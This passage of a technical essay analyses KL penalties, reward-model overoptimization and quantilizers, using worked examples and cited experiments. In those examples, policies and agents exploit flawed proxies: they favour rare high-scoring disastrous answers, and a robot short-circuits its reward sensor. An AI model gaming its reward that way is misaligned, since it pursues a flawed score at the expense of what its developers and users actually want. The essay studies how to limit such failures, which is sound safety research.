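Gans's proxy underrates A by 0.28 and B by 0.12, and overrates C by 0.24. At α = 25 the average is about 8.1, which puts the error well outside the set. This weakens the guarantee but doesn't remove it. Even the full guarantee would be of little use here, because it would ensure a true reward of at least 0.595, and the reference policy already gets 0.743.

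Another problem is that α sets both the penalty for departure and the strength of the imaginary adversary. A smaller α allows the adversary to make larger reductions, but the reward model's actual errors don't depend on α. A developer who wants the KL term to protect against those errors has to estimate them first, then choose an α that makes the adversary strong enough to cover them. The theory of deliberation costs doesn't provide a way to estimate them.

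Robustness does not single out KL either. Ortega and Lee show that a quadratic penalty, familiar from portfolio theory, corresponds to an adversary with quadratic costs, and Brekelmans and colleagues extend the analysis to a wider family of divergences. These results support some penalty on departures from π₀, but they support KL specifically only if the errors the penalty guards against grow with the logarithm of π(a)/π₀(a). Whether they do depends on the reward model.

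### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a language model trained only to maximize reward should end up producing the single highest-scoring text, or a few tied ones, even if the reward is perfect rather than a proxy. They call this distribution collapse and attribute the repetitive, less fluent output of some trained models to it.

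With a KL penalty, the optimum is the tilted policy, which has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy π₀ is the prior, exp(αU) is the likelihood of the evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior. If no score exceeds the aspiration level, this evidence can be read as the rejection sampler accepting the answer, and the tilted policy is the reference policy conditioned on that acceptance.

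Korbak and colleagues argue that this kind of training works because of the divergence. Reinforcement learning without it degenerates, while some methods that minimize a divergence from a target distribution work well without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues also separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. This distinction matters for overoptimization because the target itself can be bad. At a price of 0.005 in Gans's example, the exact posterior puts most of its probability on the hack, so a better training algorithm would only approximate a bad target more closely.

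The argument is weakest on how much evidence the reward provides. Gottwald and Braun show that ordinary Bayesian inference is a tilted policy in which U is the average log-likelihood per observation and α is the number of observations. Doubling α without new data would count every observation twice. A reward model comes with no such number, so the developer decides how much its score should count. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as producing a modest update and a weak one as treating the reward as something close to absolute truth.

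Human preferences are far from that. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known projects in which annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time. They acknowledge that their argument takes the reward model as given and that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on settings such as β. A proper Bayesian treatment would include uncertainty about the reward model in the likelihood. Here the developer has to represent it by adjusting α, which discounts reliable and unreliable scores by the same factor.

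They also mention that expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, which their account does not yet explain. In the simple case where proxy scores are normally distributed under π₀ with standard deviation σ, the tilted policy does behave this way, and its gain in proxy reward is exactly σ·√(2·KL). However, this result covers only policies that are already optimal for some α, and a policy in the middle of training need not be.

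*Conditioning Predictive Models* similarly says that the formal convergence result is unlikely to hold when developers stop training early or limit each update instead of using an explicit penalty. It treats such results as only suggestive of what happens in practice anyway.

### A resource cost is not a safety limit

Ortega and colleagues remark that calling a policy optimal means little by itself, because every policy maximizes some objective. The KL-penalized objective is principled only if there are reasons to adopt it, and the reasons found in the theory of bounded rationality apply to a different problem. In that theory, U is what the agent really wants, the true reward V does not appear, and deliberation uses the agent's own resources.

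In language model training, U is only a proxy, and deliberation does not use the agent's own resources. A fine-tuned network needs the same computation per word as the network it started from, however large the KL divergence between them. The developers do the search once, during training, and the penalty adds to their computation because they must also run the reference network to estimate the divergence.

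The two uses of β also require different responses to the same events. A faster computer reduces the resources that deliberation takes, so a bounded-rational agent should deliberate more. In Gans's example, a fall in the price per nat from 0.04 to 0.005 would make the hack the usual answer. The proxy would be no better, so a safety limit should stay the same. A more accurate reward model would justify a looser limit even on the same hardware. Higher stakes give a bounded-rational agent more reason to deliberate, since each gain in utility is worth more, but they give a designer who distrusts the proxy more reason for caution.

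Using the KL term for safety therefore requires a separate argument that departures from π₀ predict harm. That argument might start from the fact that people have already observed π₀ and found its behaviour acceptable. It might also start from the reward model's training data, because the model's scores should be most reliable near π₀ if the answers people compared came from π₀ or a similar policy. Both are claims about a particular reference policy and proxy, and a developer can check them without knowing the information cost of deliberation.

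They can also be false. If we swap the reference probabilities of A and C in Gans's example and leave every score unchanged, the hack becomes common and the best answer rare. At α = 25, the tilted policy then moves 0.59 nats, about as far as before, but the true reward falls from 0.508 to 0.415. The policy chooses the hack 96% of the time, and the KL term now penalizes moving to the best answer.

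## What a KL limit implies for the true objective

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe limiting the consequences of reward errors as the main purpose of the KL penalty in language model training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the same reason, and adds that the penalty also limits how much the policy can learn. Written out in full, the safety argument has four premises:

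1. The reference policy π₀ behaves acceptably.
2. The proxy reward is accurate for the answers that π₀ usually gives.
3. A policy with a small KL divergence from π₀ stays where the proxy is accurate.
4. The developer can choose a suitable size for the limit without knowing the true reward.

Premise 3 is mostly mathematics, and we can check it by calculation once we specify what the proxy's errors look like.

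### A ceiling on gains and losses

The largest free energy that any policy can reach is (1/α)·ln E₀[exp(αU)]. The proof of that result works for any function of the answer, so we can put the true reward V in place of U even though the optimizer never sees V. Writing t instead of α, because it is now just a positive number that we are free to choose, gives

E[V] − (1/t)·KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ (1/t)·ln E₀[exp(tV)]

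where E[V] is the average under the new policy. If the divergence is at most K, subtracting the starting value E₀[V] from both sides and rearranging gives

E[V] − E₀[V] ≤ K/t + (1/t)·ln E₀[exp(t·(V − E₀[V]))]

This is the change-of-measure inequality. It limits an average under the new policy using only K and quantities calculated under the old one.

The last term depends on how often V takes extreme values under π₀. V is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if the logarithm in that term is at most σ²t²/2 for every t, positive or negative. Roughly, its extremes are then no more common than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain is at most K/t + σ²t/2, which is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Repeating the argument with −V gives the same limit on the loss, so

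| E[V] − E₀[V] | ≤ σ√(2K)

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) treats this mainly as a ceiling on improvement that no training algorithm can exceed. For somewhat fatter tails, the ceiling gains an extra term proportional to K. Aouad and colleagues prove a version in which the amount of preference data sets a second ceiling. The limit on losses matters more for safety. It assumes nothing about the proxy, so it applies whether the policy was trained on a good reward model, trained on a bad one, or deliberately chosen to do damage.

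Because the ceiling on the loss scales with the square root of the budget, it stays relatively high at small budgets. A budget of 0.01 nats allows a loss of up to 0.14σ, 0.1 nats allows 0.45σ and 1 nat allows 1.41σ. A developer who wants to halve the worst possible loss has to cut the budget to a quarter.

If V is bounded and its highest and lowest values differ by R, then σ = R/2 always satisfies the condition, and the ceiling is R·√(K/2). In Gans's three-answer example, R is 0.5. At 0.2 nats the ceiling is 0.16, and the true reward under the tilted policy rises by 0.08. By 0.94 nats the ceiling is large enough for the true reward to fall to that of the worst answer, so beyond that point the ceiling rules nothing out.

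The same inequality also applies to the error itself, Z = U − V. If Z is sub-Gaussian under π₀ with parameter σ_Z, its average can rise by at most σ_Z√(2K), and therefore

true gain ≥ proxy gain − σ_Z√(2K)

This is probably the best mathematical version of premise 3. The developer can measure the proxy gain and K during training, so anyone who also knew σ_Z could calculate a lower bound on the true gain. For example, if U is normal under π₀ with standard deviation σ_U, the tilted policy gains σ_U√(2K) in proxy reward and at least (σ_U − σ_Z)·√(2K) in true reward. If σ_Z is smaller than σ_U, the true reward stays above its starting value at every budget, however the error and the true reward are related. But σ_Z is hard to estimate because it depends on the rarest errors, which a developer is least likely to have seen.

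### Independent normal errors

Suppose U = V + Z, where V and Z are independent and normal under π₀, with variances σ_V² and σ_Z². Tilting a normal distribution with variance s² by exp(αU) raises its mean by αs², leaves its variance unchanged, and gives it a KL divergence of α²s²/2 nats from the original. Here s² = σ_V² + σ_Z², so a KL limit of K nats corresponds to α = √(2K)/s.

Because exp(αU) = exp(αV)·exp(αZ), the tilt acts on V and Z separately. It raises the mean of V by ασ_V² and the mean of Z by ασ_Z². Substituting for α gives

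true gain = σ_V² · √( 2K / (σ_V² + σ_Z²) )

As in the result of Gao and colleagues for regressional errors, the true gain never falls. If both variances equal 1, the true gain is √K and the proxy gain is 2√K:

| KL budget (nats) | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 |

In this case a cap only reduces performance. A developer who stopped at 1 nat would give up two thirds of the true gain available at 9 nats. The gap between proxy and true reward widens throughout, from 1 to 3, so a widening gap alone does not show that overoptimization has begun.

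Noise wastes part of the allowed divergence. The divergence is the sum of α²σ_V²/2 for moving V and α²σ_Z²/2 for moving Z, and the second term produces no true reward. With equal variances, half of the divergence comes from selecting errors that raise the proxy, and a noiseless proxy would reach the same true reward with half the divergence.

This result doesn't require normal distributions. For any independent error for which exp(αZ) has a finite average, the tilt acts on V exactly as if the error were absent, and the error affects only the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and the error are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty coefficient β approaches zero. The argument fails for heavy-tailed errors because the average of exp(αZ) is then infinite.

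### Errors that depend on the true reward

A cap can help only if something makes the true reward turn downward. For a tilted policy, the condition is simple. Just as the expected proxy reward changes with α at a rate equal to the variance of U, the true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of U and V under the current policy:

dE[V]/dα = Cov(U, V) = Var(V) + Cov(V, Z)

The true reward therefore falls when higher proxy scores go with lower true rewards among the policy's current answers. Errors independent of V cannot cause this, because their covariance with V is zero and Var(V) is never negative. The error must tend to be lower where V is higher, strongly enough that their negative covariance outweighs Var(V).

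Even that does not guarantee a peak. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study a true reward and an error that are jointly normal but correlated. They model optimization as keeping only answers whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold m. If a is the variance of V, b the variance of Z and c their covariance, the average true reward of the selected answers grows like

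m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The tilted policy has the same ratio of true gain to proxy gain. The ratio can exceed 1. For example, it is 2 if the proxy halves every difference in true reward, so that U = V/2. The ratio is negative only if c is below −a, which requires the error to vary more than the true reward.

When the proxy and the true reward are jointly normal, tilting changes their means but not their covariance, so the sign of the ratio is the same at every α. The true reward therefore either keeps rising or falls from the first step, and the best budget is either unlimited or zero. For the true reward to peak at an intermediate budget, its relation to the proxy must change as the policy moves.

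Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that the correlation between proxy and true reward among the selected answers approaches zero as the threshold rises, even when the true reward is still growing, a case they call "benign". So a developer who stops training because the proxy no longer ranks the best answers well could be stopping too early.

A proxy that is right on average at every level of true reward can still fail under strong selection, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. True reward V is standard normal, and the proxy equals V except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it has an added normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. A very high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre answer with a large positive error, because answers whose true reward is that high are much rarer. As the selection threshold rises, the average true reward of the answers that score above it stays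 bounded, although V itself has no upper limit. The paper gives the limiting average as 0. Direct calculation gives 1, because mediocre answers with V close to 1 need the smallest error to pass, but the conclusion holds with either value.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence occurs in practice. The open reward models they measured appear to have light-tailed scores, and independent light-tailed errors could not have produced the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that answers with large errors may also have features that people dislike. That would explain why the true reward falls, but they leave open why the two occur together.

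### A rare answer with a large error

The simplest way to produce a peak is to put a large error on a rare answer. Suppose a model can respond in three ways:

| Answer | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 1 | 1 |
| Disastrous | 0.001 | 2 | −10 |

The proxy is exactly right for 99.9% of the reference policy's answers. A developer who drew 100 answers from π₀ and checked every score would have a 90% chance of finding no errors, so Premise 2 would seem to hold.

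Tilting the reference policy gives these results:

| α | KL (nats) | Probability of good | Probability of disastrous | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.101 | 0.089 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 22.9% | 0.6% | 0.241 | 0.166 |
| 1.4 | 0.19 | 30.5% | 1.2% | 0.330 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 43.4% | 3.2% | 0.499 | 0.110 |
| 2.5 | 0.85 | 53.5% | 6.6% | 0.667 | −0.123 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 60.4% | 12.3% | 0.849 | −0.621 |
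| Approaching ∞ | 6.91 | 0% | 100% | 2 | −10 |

At first the policy mostly replaces ordinary answers with good ones, and the true reward doubles. But the tilt also multiplies the odds of a disastrous answer relative to a good one by exp(α). At α = 1.4 the disastrous answer is twelve times as likely as it was under π₀, and beyond that point the added harm from disastrous answers outweighs the gain from more good ones. The true reward returns to its starting value at about 0.52 nats and keeps falling.

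A cap on the KL divergence is useful here. A cap of 0.19 nats would keep nearly all of the possible benefit, whereas a cap of 1 nat would permit a policy much worse than the reference. Other limits are also possible. For example, a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of the reference policy gets a true reward of 0.89 on the same three answers.

The true reward peaks only once here because, across the answers, it rises and then falls as the proxy score increases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward along such a family of policies either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. Wahi notes that the same theory allows a decline followed by an improvement. With more answers, the curve can turn more often. If we add a fourth answer with a reference probability of one in a billion, a proxy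 score of 3 and a true reward of 100, the true reward rises, falls below zero and eventually climbs to 100. A developer who sees the true reward fall therefore can't conclude from that alone that it will keep falling.

As in Gans's example, policies at the same KL divergence from the reference policy can have very different true rewards. A policy chosen to minimize the true reward within 0.19 nats would give a disastrous answer about 6% of the time, sixty times as often as the reference policy, and its true reward would be −0.53. The general ceiling, with R = 11, allows a loss of up to about 3.4.

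### How far a rare event can rise

We can calculate the worst case for a rare event exactly. Take any set of answers, such as all those that contain dangerous advice. Let p be its total probability under π₀ and q its total probability under the new policy. Treating all the answers in the set as one outcome and all the others as a second outcome can only lower the KL divergence, so a budget of K requires

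q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) ≤ K

A policy can reach this limit by multiplying the probability of every answer in the set by one factor and the probability of every answer outside it by another. The largest possible q therefore depends only on p and K. Statisticians use similar results to study classifiers that face altered data. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026) explain in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* that a classifier's worst error rate after a limited shift in the data depends only on its original error rate, not on which cases it gets wrong.

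Solving for q gives the following maximum probabilities:

| Reference probability | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3.7% | 22% | 80% |
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 41% |
| One in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 27% |

A budget of 1 nat can thus turn a one-in-a-million event into one that happens almost one time in ten. Making the event another thousand times rarer lowers this maximum probability only to 5.9%, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of p. For very small p, the maximum is roughly K/ln(1/p). Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that the maximum shrinks at this logarithmic rate for a single rare action, whereas under a fixed budget of chi-squared divergence it shrinks much faster, like √p.

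These figures conflict with the ceiling of σ√(2K) only if σ is mistaken for the standard deviation. σ has to satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition at every t, which can require a much larger value. An event with probability one in a million, scored as 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise, has a standard deviation of 0.001, but the smallest σ that satisfies the condition is 0.19. Using 0.001 instead would put the limit on the rise at 1 nat at 0.14 percentage points, which is far too low. A developer who estimated σ from the spread of a few thousand sampled scores could therefore set a budget that permits far more harm than they calculated.

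A KL limit protects much better against a single strange text. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model would score highly, and the highest-scoring one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model Llama 2-chat. Giving that text a probability of 1% requires 13.35 nats of KL divergence, and a budget of 1 nat allows less than 0.1%. But a type of behaviour can usually be worded in many ways, and the bound depends on their total probability. Each wording of a harmful piece of advice may be extremely unlikely while the advice as a whole has a probability of one in a million.

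### A fixed price and a bounded proxy

The policy that reaches the worst case need not be one that training would produce. If training finds the exact tilted policy for a fixed α, and the proxy is bounded, there is a limit on every single answer. The tilted policy multiplies the probability of answer a by exp(αU(a))/Z. Since Z is an average of exp(αU), it is at least exp(αU_min), and so

π*(a)/π₀(a) ≤ exp( α·(U_max − U_min) )

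The same limit holds for any set of answers. If proxy scores run from 0 to 1 and α = 5, no set can become more than 148 times as likely, so one that starts at one in a million stays below 0.015%. For its probability to reach 9.5%, α times the range of U would have to be at least 11.5.

A cap on the divergence does not give this protection. Suppose the proxy gives 1 to a one-in-a-million class of answers and 0 to everything else. An optimizer limited to 1 nat of divergence uses all of it to raise the probability of that class to the full 9.5%, which corresponds to an α of about 11.6. At a fixed α of 5, it would stay close to the reference policy. This is a reason to prefer a penalty to a cap, if the developer can control the proxy's range.

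The effect of a fixed KL penalty depends on the scale of the scores, just as it did in Gans's example. Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the maximum factor from 148 to 148¹⁰, which is too large to be a practical limit. Most reward models have no fixed range, as Mroueh points out, because their final layer can output any number. Developers can clip the scores, but they then have to choose the range as well as the penalty.

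The limit also depends on whether the policy's actions have predictable results. When a language model writes text, each word is added to what came before, so the limit carries over to the whole answer. If the total reward lies between 0 and H, no answer becomes more than exp(H/β) times as likely as under π₀. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, shows that this argument fails when actions have uncertain results, as they do for an agent in a changing environment. The penalized optimum can then make some sequences of events more than exp(H/β) times as likely, because each time an action turns out worse than expected, the policy can depart from π₀ again to pursue the remaining reward. Liu proves a weaker guarantee, that an event's probability under π₀ is at least a constant times a power of its new probability. The exponent grows with H/β,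 so the guarantee weakens as β falls or the task gets longer.

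## Quantilizers compared with KL penalties

A KL budget of 1 nat allows a one-in-a-million event to happen almost one time in ten because it limits only the average log ratio between new and old probabilities. A quantilizer limits the ratio for every action. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper as a safer alternative to maximizing a utility function that leaves out things its designers care about. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of a system built to cure cancer that could lower cancer rates by making some other fatal disease more common. If the reference policy almost never takes such an action, a quantilizer will rarely take it either, however highly the action scores.

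### Definition and cost bound

A q-quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward and samples from the reference policy restricted to the top fraction q. The fraction is a share of reference probability, not of the number of actions. Let m be the lowest score such that the actions scoring above m have a total reference probability P of at most q. The quantilizer's probabilities are then:

- π₀(a)/q for each action that scores above m
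- the remaining 1 − P/q for the action that scores exactly m (tied actions share it in proportion to their reference probabilities)
- zero for every action that scores below m

At q = 1, the quantilizer is the reference policy. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximizer that chooses only among actions the reference policy sometimes takes.

This is almost exactly the search from which Ortega and colleagues derived their cost of deliberation. Here the target set is the top fraction q, so the search takes 1/q draws on average and its information cost is ln(1/q) nats.

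No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. This is immediate for actions above the threshold. At the threshold it holds because P plus the probability of the threshold actions is at least q, so the remaining probability, (q − P)/q, is at most 1/q times theirs. For any cost function c that is never negative, it follows that

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (π₀(a)/q)·c(a) = E₀[c]/q

The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most ten times that of the reference policy, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most a hundred times that. The bound holds for every non-negative cost function, so the designer doesn't have to know which one is correct.

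To apply this to a proxy, let c(a) be the amount by which the proxy overrates an action, counted as zero if the proxy is right or too low. If k is the average of c under the reference policy, then

E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q

The designer needs only one number about the proxy's errors, k, which is an average under a policy the designer can sample from. This makes k easier to estimate than the sub-Gaussian parameter in the KL bound, though sampling can still miss rare errors. If all the overrating comes from one answer in a thousand, the designer has to check about 3,000 sampled answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one overrated answer.

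### Why no policy gains more under the same guarantee

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer gets the highest proxy reward of any policy with this cost guarantee. The guarantee is that the policy's expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference policy's for every non-negative cost function. One such function equals 1 for a single action and 0 for all the others, so the action's probability can be at most 1/q times its reference probability. The same argument applies to every action, so the guarantee is equivalent to a separate limit on each action's probability.

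The quantilizer is the policy that gets the most proxy reward under these ceilings. It gives the highest-scoring action all the probability its ceiling allows, then does the same for the next-highest, and stops when the probabilities sum to one.

The theorem is most useful to a designer who knows k and nothing else about the errors. A policy's expected loss is greatest when all the overrating falls on the action whose probability has risen by the largest factor. If that factor is r, the expected loss is r·k. The loss has no limit if the policy takes an action the reference policy never takes. Therefore, no policy gains more proxy reward than a quantilizer with the same worst-case loss.

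We can also read this as a game against an adversary, as with free energy, but this adversary is more dangerous because it faces no exponential penalty for large reductions. Its average reduction under π₀ is limited to k, but it can concentrate the whole reduction on a single rare action a, lowering that action's value by k/π₀(a).

A designer who knows more about the errors can sometimes do better than a quantilizer. However, Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that some other compromises between imitation and optimization have no guarantee. For example, an agent that maximizes U(a) plus a bonus for actions that are common under π₀ will usually settle on a single action, and if there are very many actions and each has a tiny reference probability, the possible loss has no useful limit. The KL objective avoids settling on one action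 because it also penalizes the log-probability that the new policy gives to an action.

### The same divergence with a different limit

A quantilizer's log ratio is ln(1/q) for every action above the threshold. Its KL divergence is therefore exactly ln(1/q) if the threshold falls between actions, and smaller if the threshold splits an action's probability. At q = 1/e, the divergence is at most 1 nat, and the probability of a one-in-a-million event rises to at most 2.7 in a million. At q = e⁻⁵, the divergence is at most 5 nats and the event's probability is at most 148 in a million, while a KL cap of 5 nats allows that probability to reach 41%.

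For the three answers in the previous section (ordinary, good and disastrous), a 0.1-quantilizer diverges from the reference policy by 2.3 nats. The top tenth of the reference policy's probability consists of 0.099 on the good answer and 0.001 on the disastrous one. The tilted policy reaches the same divergence at α ≈ 3.75.

| Policy | KL (nats) | Probability of good | Probability of disastrous | Proxy reward | True reward |
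|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Tilted, α ≈ 3.75 | 2.30 | 60.9% | 26.0% | 1.13 | −2.0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.30 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 1.01 | 0.89 |

The tilted policy has the higher proxy reward because it maximizes proxy reward for a given divergence. It does this by multiplying the odds of a disastrous answer relative to a good one by 42. The quantilizer leaves those odds at 1 to 99 because it treats all answers in the top fraction alike. Even at the best α, the tilted policy's true reward is only 0.18.

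The worst-case formula is exact in this example. The proxy overrates the disastrous answer by 12, so k is 0.012, and the quantilizer's guaranteed true reward is 1.01 − 0.12 = 0.89. The tilted policy makes that answer 260 times as likely, which lowers its true reward by 260 × 0.012, or about 3.1, to −2.0.

The choice of q = 0.1 favors the quantilizer, because that threshold falls exactly between the good answer and the ordinary one. The true reward is 0.45 at q = 0.2 and −0.10 at q = 0.01, and at q = 0.001 the quantilizer always gives the disastrous answer. Below about q = 0.012 it does worse than the reference policy, so a quantilizer can overoptimize too.

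The quantilizer uses only the proxy's ranking of answers, so it does not depend on the proxy's scale, as the tilted policy does at a fixed α. Gans describes the effect of a misspecified reward as an extra factor in the tilt that depends on the spurious part of the score. With exponential weights, that factor can be arbitrarily large. In a quantilizer, an error can at most lift an answer from below the threshold into the top fraction, where its probability is 1/q times its reference probability, however large the error is.

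### When tilting does better

Ignoring the size of the scores hurts a quantilizer when the scores are informative. Suppose that the true reward and the error are independent and normal with variance 1, as in the earlier example where a KL cap only reduced performance. At 2.3 nats, the tilted policy gains 1.52 in true reward and the 0.1-quantilizer gains 1.24. The quantilizer gains less because it puts much of its probability on answers that barely reach the top tenth, whereas the tilted policy shifts the whole distribution upward.

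The difference is larger if the rare answer is excellent. Suppose the true reward of the disastrous answer in the three-answer example is +10 instead of −10, with all the probabilities and proxy scores unchanged. Both policies stay the same, since neither depends on the true reward, but the tilted policy now gets 3.2 and the quantilizer gets 1.09. A ceiling on the probability ratio limits unexpected benefits as strictly as unexpected harms, so it is attractive mainly when a rare, high-scoring action is more likely to exploit the proxy than to be truly good.

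The tilted policy's ratios also have a ceiling if α is fixed and the proxy is bounded, but the policy gets less proxy reward than a quantilizer with the same ceiling. In the original example, a quantilizer with the same maximum factor of 260 would have a proxy reward of 1.26, compared with 1.13 for the tilted policy. Its true reward would also be slightly better, at −1.9. Each policy is optimal for its own constraint, so the choice depends on whether the designer cares more about the average log ratio or the largest ratio. The largest ratio seems more relevant for rare catastrophes.

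### Best-of-n as an approximate quantilizer

Best-of-n sampling also limits how much an answer's probability can rise above its reference probability. An answer can be selected only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its reference probability. Expected cost is therefore at most n times the reference policy's cost, the same bound that a quantilizer with q = 1/n guarantees. By the optimality theorem, best-of-n can't gain more proxy reward than that quantilizer.

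Best-of-n usually raises the proxy score a little less than a 1/n-quantilizer does. If proxy scores are normal with standard deviation 1, best-of-10 raises the average score by 1.54 and a 0.1-quantilizer raises it by 1.75. In the three-answer example, best-of-10 gives a good answer 64% of the time and a disastrous one 1% of the time, for a true reward of 0.54. At the same divergence, 0.89 nats, the tilted policy's true reward is about −0.15.

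The method comes closer to true quantilization if the developer draws N answers and picks one at random from the best M, instead of keeping only the best one. On average, an answer with reference probability p appears Np times among the draws, and each appearance has at most a 1/M chance of selection, so the ratio of the answer's selection probability to p is at most N/M. With N = 100 and M = 10, this limit is still ten and the average score rises by about 1.73, nearly as much as under exact quantilization, but the developer has to draw a hundred answers instead of ten.

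*Quantilization*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems too pessimistic for a single answer from a language model, since the developer can sample from π₀ directly and score the results. The main drawback is that a quantilizer needs about 1/q draws for every answer, whereas a KL penalty requires one long training run, after which each answer takes a single draw. Training a network to imitate the quantilizer's choices would remove the need for repeated draws, but the network would only approximate the quantilizer, and the ceiling on each ratio would no longer be certain.

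### When quantilizing beats imitation

A designer who worries about the proxy can always ignore it and imitate the reference policy. Carey analyses when quantilizing offers a better guarantee than that. If the proxy only ever overrates actions, the imitator is sure of E₀[U] − k and the quantilizer of E_Q[U] − k/q. Quantilizing has the better guarantee when

E_Q[U] − E₀[U] > k·(1/q − 1)

In the three-answer example, the left side is 0.91 and the right side is 0.11. For normal proxy scores with standard deviation 1, a 0.5-quantilizer has a better guarantee than imitation if k is below 0.80. The limit falls to 0.20 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 0.027 for a 0.01-quantilizer. Strong selection is therefore worth the risk only if the proxy is very accurate on the reference policy's actions. If the proxy scores all actions nearly the same, imitation has the better guarantee unless k is negligible.

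The guarantees change when the proxy can also underrate actions. Carey assumes the designer knows only the net error under π₀, so hidden benefits may offset hidden harms. If the benefits can be arbitrarily large but the harm of any one action is limited, either full optimization or pure imitation gives the best guarantee, and a quantilizer in between never does. If benefits and harms are both unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee, because any other policy takes some actions less often than π₀ does, and those actions might have the hidden benefits.

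Suppose 1% of the reference policy's actions do 1,000 units of hidden harm and another 1% do 1,000 units of hidden good. The net error is zero, so imitation is harmless on average. If the harmful actions score well on the proxy and the beneficial ones don't, a 0.1-quantilizer takes the harmful actions 10% of the time and never takes the beneficial ones, for an expected loss of 100. The bound on expected harm still holds, since average harm has risen tenfold from 10, but the assumption that good average behaviour implies little harm fails.

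### Experiments with quantilizers

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents that observe the wrong reward in some states. A house robot, for instance, might get the maximum reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. Regret is the true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. They prove that if any pattern of corruption is possible, no agent can cut its worst-case regret below half of the maximum, so doing better requires some assumption about the errors.

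Their assumptions are that only a fraction f of states are corrupt, that high-reward states are common, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. The quantilizing agent explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ, and remains in it. At least a fraction 1 − δ of all states qualify, and in the worst case every corrupt state is among them with a true reward of zero. The average true reward is therefore at least

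δ · (1 − f/(1 − δ))

which is largest at δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, regret is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward-maximizing agents they analyse can have regret close to 1 under the same conditions.

They also argue that softmax, the usual way to randomize with exponential weights, gives no comparable protection. In their example, one action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and many other actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Softmax nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while the quantilizer goes to each state half the time. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because softmax randomizes over actions here and the quantilizer randomizes over states. A tilted policy with a uniform reference over the two states would also split almost evenly, and a quantilizer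 with a uniform reference over actions would usually go to the corrupt state. The example is therefore better evidence about the choice of reference distribution than about exponential weights.

Everitt and colleagues then tested the agents in a small gridworld. It had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Empty tiles gave 0.1. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward, with the quantilizing agent at three thresholds:

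| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, got stuck on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent did much better when several goal tiles were available, but its results varied widely between runs because a run that settled on the corrupt tile got almost nothing.

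With one goal tile, all three thresholds admit the same two tiles, the goal and the corrupt one, so an even choice between them should have produced about 0.45 each time. Instead, the results fell from 0.38 to 0.05, which suggests that the agent in the experiment did not choose evenly, even though the definition requires it. According to the paper, the general version of the agent, for worlds where it can't stay in one place, is impractical because it has to estimate the value of every fixed policy.

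Carey ran larger tests with human demonstrations as the reference. In each of three simulated tasks, the agent received a proxy in place of the true reward:

- Mountain Car: the task is to drive out of a valley to a finish line quickly. The proxy rewards being far to the right. There were 901 demonstrations.
- Hopper: a one-legged robot should stay upright and move forward. The proxy rewards leaning forward at the ankle. There were 3,835 demonstrations.
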